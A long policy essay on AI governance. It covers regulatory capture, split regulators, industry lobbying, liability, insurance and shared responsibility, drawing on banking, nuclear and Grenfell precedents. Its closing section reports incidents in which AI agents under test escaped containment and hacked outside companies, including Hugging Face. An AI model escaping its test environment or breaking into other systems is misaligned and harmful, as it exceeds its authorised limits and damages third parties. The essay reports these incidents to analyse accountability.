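Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman developed the theory in the 1970s. Companies care intensely about the rules for their industry, while most members of the public have too little at stake to keep track of them, so the regulator mainly hears from companies. Capture can happen without bribes, because a regulator may depend on companies for information, fees or its staff's next jobs. It can also lead to strict rules, which Stigler pointed out that established companies may want in order to keep out competitors.

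### Why splitting authority can help

Dividing the work among several regulators can make corruption easier to prevent, even if all of them are corruptible, because a regulator that sees only part of a company's affairs doesn't know how much its silence is worth to the company. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed this with a mathematical model.

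Suppose two regulators inspect different parts of an AI developer's work, and the first finds a serious problem. If the second finds nothing, the first regulator's silence is worth $10 million to the developer, which can then sell its model without limits. If the second also finds a problem, that silence is worth only $4 million, because the second regulator's report will restrict the model anyway. A single regulator who inspected everything would know when it could demand a bribe of the full $10 million. A regulator who has seen only half would have to ask for $4 million or less to be sure of being paid, so the government could keep it honest with a much smaller reward for reporting problems.

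According to Laffont and Martimort, the result holds as long as regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company would accept in every case. A bolder regulator might ask for $10 million and risk a refusal. The protection would also weaken if the regulators shared their findings before reporting, since each would learn how much its silence was worth. This is a problem for polycentric governance, which needs authorities to take account of one another, but regulators could avoid it by filing their findings separately before comparing them.

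In this example, the developer has to deal with both regulators whether it likes them or not. Many companies can choose.

### Two examiners for the same bank

An American bank can have a state or a national charter, and its choice determines who regulates it. Supporters say this lets banks escape an overbearing regulator and pushes agencies to drop unnecessary rules. Critics have long worried about a "competition for laxity". It is hard to tell who is right by comparing regulators' records, because weak banks may seek out lenient regulators.

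*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how state and federal examiners rated the same banks. Banks with state charters also have a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, state and federal examiners began taking turns at most healthy state-chartered banks, every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, a bank's condition couldn't explain why one set of examiners was consistently harsher.

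Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to a 2013 manuscript by Agarwal and colleagues that covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the ratings of banks' management, where examiners have the most discretion.

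Under federal examiners, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit, but their lending grew just as fast. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, so the real gap in toughness may be larger than the gap in ratings. An AI developer that knows when a strict evaluator is coming could prepare in the same way.

The states' leniency seems to have done harm, though tougher ratings aren't necessarily better. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed and where banks repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. A bank with a gap one standard deviation larger was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and that a healthy economy may need some banks to take risks and fail.

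Before the rotation began, state and federal regulators both oversaw these banks in every period. Once the regulators started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts (savings and loan associations), whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as leniency, assuming that the stricter regulator had prevailed when both were present. If so, shared authority worked like a rule that every reviewer must approve, and the rotation weakened that check.

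### Was it capture?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between state and federal examiners mainly to concern for the local economy. State examiners became more lenient when times were bad, and a one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by about half. Resources mattered too, since states that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

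The published paper reports no support for regulators' self-interest as a cause, although Agarwal and colleagues had said in a 2012 draft that capture could explain some of the differences between states. In the later analysis, measures of corruption in state government mostly didn't predict leniency. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were tougher, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners were doing favors for future employers.

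This evidence doesn't rule out capture. Agarwal and colleagues also treat moves into finance as a sign of good examiners, so their measure doesn't separate skill from temptation. States charged banks for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not charge for examinations, and state examiners were particularly lenient with large banks, which pay the highest fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could explain the leniency too, and the researchers had no data on the exact fees.

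A regulator that protects local jobs can also act much like a captured one. A national government that regards its AI companies as essential to growth and to competition with China is in much the same position as a state examiner during a recession. An AI regulator in Washington might therefore have the same bias that Agarwal and colleagues found in state regulators.

### Countrywide changes its regulator

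Federal regulators can be lenient too, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) became the best-known example. It regulated thrifts, which specialize in mortgages. The law professor Patricia McCoy (2009) told a Senate committee that the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, depended almost entirely on fees from the institutions they regulated. An agency lost those fees when a bank switched to a charter under a different regulator.

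The OTS could also offer an exemption from state lending laws, which it declared for federal thrifts in 1996. This exemption became much more valuable as states cracked down on predatory mortgages, and by the end of 2005, 29 states had passed broad laws against abusive lending. National banks asked the OCC for the same exemption, and it granted one in 2004. According to McCoy, the OCC knew that the banks might otherwise become thrifts.

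In December 2006 Countrywide, the nation's largest mortgage lender, applied to turn its national bank into a thrift, which would move $88.9 billion of assets from supervision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*. National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* reports that the company said it wanted greater efficiency and a single primary regulator. The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis instead attributed the switch to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of a type of risky mortgage the company sold. McCoy adds that the OTS had reportedly promised to be a "less antagonistic" regulator.

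The application took three months. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (5 March 2007) says the agency considered comments from the Federal Reserve and the OCC and imposed numerous conditions. By then Countrywide had made many of its bad loans under other regulators, so the switch can't explain most of its losses. Bank of America bought the company in 2008.

By that November, the government had seized three of the largest institutions the OTS regulated, IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey, according to UPI (2008). Washington Mutual was the largest bank failure in American history, and a Senate investigation found that it had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. The FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits, had wanted to examine it more closely. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental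 Affairs Committee that the OTS had at times acted like a "guard dog" for Washington Mutual by trying to keep the FDIC away. A second regulator is much less useful if it needs the first one's cooperation to examine a bank. Congress voted to abolish the OTS in 2010.

McCoy blames the mortgage crisis on a fragmented system that made regulators compete for jurisdiction. But her testimony also contains evidence against relying on one authority. From 1994, the Federal Reserve could have banned abusive practices by all US mortgage lenders, and lenders couldn't have escaped the ban by changing charters. It didn't use that power until July 2008. Meanwhile, authorities in 44 states won a $484 million settlement from Household Finance in 2002, and 49 states won $325 million from Ameriquest in 2006.

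These states were tougher on lenders than federal regulators were, whereas state bank examiners were more lenient. One likely reason is that attorneys general answer to voters, including borrowers, and aren't funded by lenders' fees. A lender also can't choose which attorney general protects its customers, although national banks and federal thrifts could avoid many of the state laws through preemption.

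### The industry's money and positions

AI companies have put money on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favors national rules over differing state rules. Meta set up its own groups to support candidates in state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

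Election results are a poor measure of what this money bought, since political groups often support candidates who would have won anyway. The campaign for a single national standard did not get the law it wanted in 2026, and Broadband Breakfast says it entered the new Congress after "a run of setbacks". Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined two issues, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about catastrophic risk.

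The companies have also disagreed about particular bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which Anthropic denied.

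Sacks's charge resembles Stigler's point that established companies can benefit from strict rules. SB 53 would be an odd way to help them, because it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and spares most start-ups. The split between the companies is still useful to regulators. If one developer tells a legislature that a safety test is impossible, a rival that already runs the test can contradict it. Regulators lose that check when all the developers want the same thing.

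An industry has good reasons to prefer a single venue, since companies spend money both complying with different rules and fighting them. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. In March 2026 it opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and in May it asked the governor to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. A company that loses in Connecticut can win the same argument in Congress and displace laws in every state at once. Cihon and colleagues saw the same advantage for lobbyists in a central international body.

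A company that prefers a single venue may want uniform rules rather than weak ones. If so, it should accept a strict national law as readily as a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, came close to offering developers such a law, with outside audits in exchange for limits on state law. Nine organizations praised the bill in statements that Representative Trahan's office published that month. CCIA was not among them, but that is little evidence of what it wants. Its response to a national law with strict audits would be better evidence.

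### The chip-export cases

Companies that export advanced chips can't choose their regulator, because the law makes the Commerce Department responsible for licensing. In November 2026, the department was nevertheless accused of being too accommodating to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

Lau and colleagues summarize New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lawmakers criticized the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not acting against Megaspeed sooner, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced his decisions. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.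 On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

The sequence of events doesn't show that Nvidia got the investigation moved. Sending a case to prosecutors can mean taking it more seriously, since the Justice Department can bring criminal charges and Commerce can't. The inquiry would need to find out what Nvidia's lawyers asked for, who decided to transfer the case, and whether the agents objected.

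The other allegation concerns licenses. The Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The chips had not shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The administration had decided in December 2025 to allow such sales, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Commerce may therefore have issued the licenses to carry out White House policy, not because Nvidia had captured the agency.

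Even without proof of wrongdoing, the episode weakens the idea that a single regulator, assigned by law and funded by taxpayers, is safe from industry pressure. Other institutions exposed the facts. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records, and the Pentagon's separate list made it possible to question the approvals. This supports Laffont and Martimort's case for dividing information among several bodies, though here the scrutiny came after Commerce had approved the licenses. The episode is also relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. If the developer had influence over the secretary, a state or another agency would need its own power to respond.

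### Who chooses the regulator

Having several regulators helps most when the law decides which of them a company must face, and does most harm when the company can choose. Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The experiment assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made all three changes together, it can't show how much each contributed.

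AI developers already have some of the choices that Countrywide had. Under California's SB 813, a developer that wants an audit can pick its own verifier. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would avoid duplicate work but also let the developer choose whose standard to meet. California could accept outside standards more safely if it decided which ones were strict enough and withdrew its approval when they became weaker.

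Assigning a regulator by law doesn't remove every bias, as the state bank examiners show. Agarwal and colleagues suggest "tripwires" that let a more distant regulator intervene, especially in hard times and at large institutions. Similarly, a report that an AI system had escaped its test environment could automatically give a second regulator the right to inspect the developer without the first regulator's permission.

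No one can assign developers to regulators across national borders. A government can apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does, but a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally can still choose which country to do this in.

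## Can courts and insurers discipline AI developers?

Courts and insurers might govern AI developers without a new agency, because a developer can't choose who sues it, even when it can choose its regulator. A court makes a developer pay for harm its models cause. The developer buys insurance against such payments, and the insurer charges a careless developer more or refuses to cover it. The developer then takes more care so that its insurance is cheaper.

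Insurers have monitored the safety of other dangerous machines. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, since it would have to pay if one exploded. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes control risk better than governments can. But *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often lack the incentive or the ability to make their customers much safer. An insurer can also profit from a risky customer by charging it a higher premium.

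### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would bankrupt it. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million.

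Suppose a safety measure that costs $2 billion would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion but save the developer only $0.25 billion in expected damages. Whether a richer developer would pay for the measure depends on the legal rule. Strict liability would require it to pay for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, so adopting the measure would free it from liability altogether.

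| Developer's assets | Expected damages without the measure | Worth $2 billion under strict liability? | Worth $2 billion under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| $131 billion | $1.3 billion | No | No |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

A negligence rule gives a company with limited assets more reason to be careful, but only if courts can tell which precautions were reasonable. That is difficult when experts disagree about how to make a model safe.

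The second row is close to Anthropic's position. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at over $1 trillion. Its owners would not want to lose that value, with or without a lawsuit. But much of it depends on future sales, which could vanish after a catastrophe, so it might not be available to compensate victims.

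Insurance alone doesn't solve this. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion, but a developer in the position Shavell describes expects to lose only $0.5 billion without insurance, so it has little financial reason to buy the cover. An insurer also can't pay out more than it owns.

Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same AI model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses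 could accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

Past claims don't help insurers much in pricing catastrophic AI risks. RAND found that misinformation dominated recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated in intellectual property. An insurer can't learn much from either about how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In American law, someone who sues over a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless, but someone who sues over a defective product often doesn't. Much of the litigation against AI developers therefore concerns whether a chatbot is a product.

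The most important ruling so far came in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbots, killed himself. The judge let her product liability claims continue because they concerned the app's design. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's early ruling, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026.

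In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the product liability claims would probably fail, though negligence claims could continue.

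A federal ruling in April left the product question open. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and their estates sued OpenAI in different courts. OpenAI called this improper forum shopping, but the judge let both cases proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three, including one over the suicide of a 15-year-old. Another family sued over an epilepsy death, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

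The cases most relevant to catastrophic misuse concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's family alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), the company argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept the first argument broadly, a developer could raise it after terrorists used its model to make a weapon.

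California law bars developers from avoiding liability by claiming that their AI caused the harm autonomously, a defense that would matter if a model escaped human control. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, cite this law in a suit against OpenAI described in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They also want the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which would be a rare use of a court's power to stop a deployment.

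Lawsuits seem to have changed some products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. In November, Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended chats. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

Courts can also make AI companies pay large sums. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, which its insurance didn't fully cover. But copyright law lets courts award damages for each copied work without proof of the author's loss, and there is no such formula for a catastrophe that almost happened.

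### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Ordinary business policies often cover a new risk because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* also describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to AI used "by any person or entity".

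Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can file an exclusion without adding it to any policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports wider use. The two accounts could both be right, since a few thousand policies are a small part of the American market.

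An AI exclusion in an insurance policy does not discipline companies if it treats careful and careless ones alike. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Exclusions may still put indirect pressure on developers if businesses that lose their cover ask developers to bear the risk. Sellers reports that Anthropic already has uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses.

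Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has advertised cover of up to $50 million for businesses whose AI agents pass an audit against its safety standard. This makes safety a condition of cover, as intended, but on a small scale and mostly for companies that use AI agents. Other policies have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Since developers don't fully understand their own models, the "black-box" exclusion might apply to every frontier model.

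Frontier developers have much less insurance than they would need to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss, though one source disputed the figure. A year later, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The filing describes the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so this warning doesn't show how much insurers could pay.

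No frontier developer has publicly said that it delayed a model or added a safety test to get insurance. Developers may have made such changes privately, but for now there is little reason to think that insurers restrain them.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes this for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms. A developer required to buy insurance would also have to let the insurer inspect its work.

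It is hard to decide how much cover the law should require. If it required $1 trillion, no insurer could honestly provide it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. If it required $10 billion, it would add little to what a rich developer could already pay, though the insurer would at least inspect the developer. The inspections would need to be good, because Shavell's analysis implies that insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions.

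A government could share the largest losses. After the September 11 attacks, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer cover for it and promised to pay part of very large claims. The government charged no premium in advance. Doing the same for AI would keep insurance available but would hide much of the cost of dangerous conduct from developers.

### A shared pool

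The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Today, the operator of a large American plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps liability at that level, although Congress can provide more money.

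A pool gives companies a reason to care about each other's safety, as American utilities did when they set up INPO to inspect their plants. If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after an accident, a careful one could lose $20 billion because of a careless rival, so it would want the power to inspect that rival. Ball points out that antitrust law makes it risky for developers to share safety information directly, so they would probably need to share it through an independent body.

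Critics object to the cap, which shifts the cost of the worst accidents from the industry to victims and taxpayers. It could also make an AI developer less careful. A developer with $500 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm expects to pay $5 billion without a cap. A $20 billion cap on its liability would reduce that expected payment to $0.2 billion. An AI pool would work better if each developer remained liable for its own accidents up to everything it owned, and the other developers' contributions were added to that. But developers would have much less reason to support such a law.

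The nuclear pool has also never had to pay. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the private insurance coverage. Nobody knows whether dozens of companies would pay promptly after a much worse accident.

### Charging for near misses

Another approach is to make developers pay for dangerous conduct before it bankrupts them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages when a model causes limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends wider use of punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

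Suppose that for every $1 trillion catastrophe there are 100 near misses, each causing $10 million of damage. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, developers would pay the full cost of the catastrophe in advance. But that would be 1,000 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional. Nine times the harm would be only $90 million, less than 1 percent of the $10 billion needed. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that misconduct could have caused, which might justify more, but a jury would still have to guess how often near misses turn into catastrophes.

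Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. California doesn't allow companies to insure against them, so insurers there would have no reason to price this risk or inspect for it. Very large penalties would also tempt developers to hide near misses that regulators need to know about.

### What claims and prices could show

Cyber insurance suggests how insurers could discipline AI developers. After a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers began asking customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Insurers could do this because they had many similar claims and knew of an inexpensive precaution.

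The first sign that insurers are disciplining AI developers would be premiums that differ between developers of similar size. If a developer with properly isolated test environments pays less than one without them, the insurer is pricing safety. If insurers base premiums only on revenue and cut cover after every scare, they are protecting themselves without changing developers' conduct. If premiums reflect safety, developers that pay less should also have fewer incidents later, after adjusting for how much they disclose.

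Researchers could use renewal dates to test whether insurance causes the change. If an insurer introduced an audit requirement in January, they could compare customers that had to renew that month with similar customers that renewed in July. Fewer containment failures in the first group during those six months would be good evidence that the requirement worked. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison, so researchers would have to start with the many companies that use AI agents.

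Researchers could test whether lawsuits discipline developers by checking whether companies sued over a feature fix it sooner than rivals that face no such suit. They would need to know what the plaintiffs found and what each company changed, but confidential settlements often hide this. Insurers also keep claims and prices private. A regulator could require developers and insurers to report this information without naming victims, and could ask insurers to include any case in which a developer changed or delayed a model to keep its insurance.

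## When responsibility is shared, who answers?

Lawsuits and insurance premiums depend on deciding who is responsible for a harm, which is difficult when several organizations contributed to it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands". People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person helped cause it, knew or should have known what might happen, and had a choice. When many people contribute, one can argue that the harm would have happened without him, another that she didn't know what the others were doing, and another that he was following orders. If every excuse is valid, nobody is to blame for a harm that people clearly caused.

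Thompson thought the two usual answers distort what responsibility means. One blames whoever is at the top, even for things that person couldn't have known. The other blames the whole organization, which treats the engineer who objected the same as the manager who overruled her. He argued for judging people by what they personally caused and chose, and for examining their excuses. "Someone else would have done it," for example, is a poor excuse because everyone involved could say it.

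Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent harm, to explain it or to repair it, and sharing affects each of these differently. Two people can both have the full duty to prevent an accident, which makes the accident less likely unless each leaves the work to the other. Explaining is harder to share, because each participant knows only part of what happened and may want to leave out embarrassing details, so someone needs the power to collect all their accounts. Repair is the easiest to divide, since companies can split a bill in any proportion, but victims may go unpaid if one of the companies has no money.

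### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of public housing in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at almost every stage:

- **Manufacturers.** Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing how badly they burned when folded into the shape used at Grenfell, and concealed the danger from 2005 onward. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a fire test with the help of fire-resistant boards that it left out of its description of the test.
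- **Certifiers.** The British Board of Agrément certified Arconic's panels without getting all the test results.
- **Designers.** The architect did not recognize that the panels were dangerous. A fire engineering firm wrote in a draft that the work would not make external fire spread worse and that a later analysis would confirm this. The firm never produced the analysis, and nobody made sure that it did.
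- **Building control.** The local council's inspectors approved the work without properly checking the design.
- **Government.** Officials had known since a 2001 test that similar panels could burn violently, but they kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

According to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, the inquiry was particularly critical of Arconic and the architect, and found the government's fire safety guidance inadequate.

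In principle, several organizations could have kept the panels off the building, but many of the later checks relied on earlier ones. Designers who read a certificate based on incomplete data from Arconic couldn't learn from it what Arconic had withheld. The cladding subcontractor seems to have thought it needn't worry much about fire because others, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. Building control, in turn, relied too much on the professionals. Some reliance is unavoidable, since an architect can't personally fire-test every product, but it becomes dangerous when nobody in the chain checks the original evidence.

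In 2020, the inquiry's lead lawyer complained of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" among the companies, and Osborne Clarke's *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report and its potential impact* (2024) applies the phrase to the report's findings. About 900 survivors, bereaved relatives and residents settled civil claims in 2023 for a reported £150 million, more than a year before the final report. The criminal process is taking longer. In 2024, police were investigating 19 organizations and 58 people, and Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* says that no defendant was likely to appear in court before 2027.

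Even a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses could not make everyone testify. Several people who had worked for Arconic's French subsidiary refused, citing French law. An inquiry into an AI accident could easily face the same problem, since a developer, its contractor and the victim may be in different countries.

The inquiry blamed part of the failure on fragmented regulation and recommended a single construction regulator. This is good evidence for a lead authority in that industry. But when the British government accepted the idea in 2025, it declined to let the new regulator test and certify products, because the regulator would then have had to oversee its own work.

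### Duties along the AI supply chain

Several organizations may be involved in building, testing and using an AI system. A developer trains the model, often on a cloud company's computers, and an outside evaluator may test it. A deployer, such as a hospital or bank, then uses it in its work or offers it to the public. A hospital may rely on the developer's published safety report, which is based on an evaluator's tests of an earlier version of the model. The developer may assume that the hospital will test the model on its own patients. Even if each assumption seems reasonable, the model can reach patients without anyone having tested it for that use.

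The EU's AI Act gives the parties in this chain very different duties:

| Party | What it is well placed to do | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test, change or withhold the model | Control serious risks from frontier models; give technical information to companies that build on a model |
| Cloud host | Notice very large training runs; cut off computing power | Few; a supplier to a high-risk system must agree in writing to help its provider |
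| Outside evaluator | Find dangers and contain its own tests | None specific to evaluators that a frontier developer hires; the contract sets their duties |
| Deployer | See how the system works in practice; stop using it | For high-risk uses, from December 2027 at the earliest: follow instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and report serious incidents |
| User | Report harmful output | None for purely personal use |

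The Act also specifies when responsibility moves from one company to another. If a company adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, it becomes the "provider" and takes on most of the duties for that system. The original developer must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer could therefore forbid such uses in its terms, knowing that some customers will ignore the terms, and leave those customers without the information they need. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A modification that removes a model's safeguards using little computation would fall far below that threshold.

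The Act mostly excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is a weak guide to who should answer when a test goes wrong.

### Meta and its contractor

In August 2026, Meta blamed Irregular's faulty test setup for a Meta model's break-in at another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. In its statement, Meta explained how the model got onto the internet, but not what Meta had done to check the setup beforehand.

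Irregular later accepted that its engineers had made a mistake by giving a fictional target a name that matched a real web address. It added that the real site lacked several common security practices, and promised clearer agreements with customers about how each test works. But The Record points out that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total.

Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised to check its contractors' work more rigorously. This is a better answer than Meta's on prevention, but accepting responsibility for the fixes doesn't commit Anthropic to paying for the damage.

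Neither Meta nor Irregular appears to have faced a lawsuit or a penalty over the breach. The early reports did not name the company that Meta's model attacked, so outsiders couldn't ask how the breach had harmed it or whether anyone had compensated it.

An advocacy group called LASST and California's attorney general have both sued OpenAI since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive had no plans to sue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026). LASST says it can bring its case because it spent its own staff time and money dealing with the incident, Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports. California's suit, filed in November, concerns OpenAI's testing and alleges that agents had escaped the company's control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California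 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether these claims are true. But the suits show an advantage of having many centers of authority, because others can still sue a developer when the victim prefers to stay on good terms with it.

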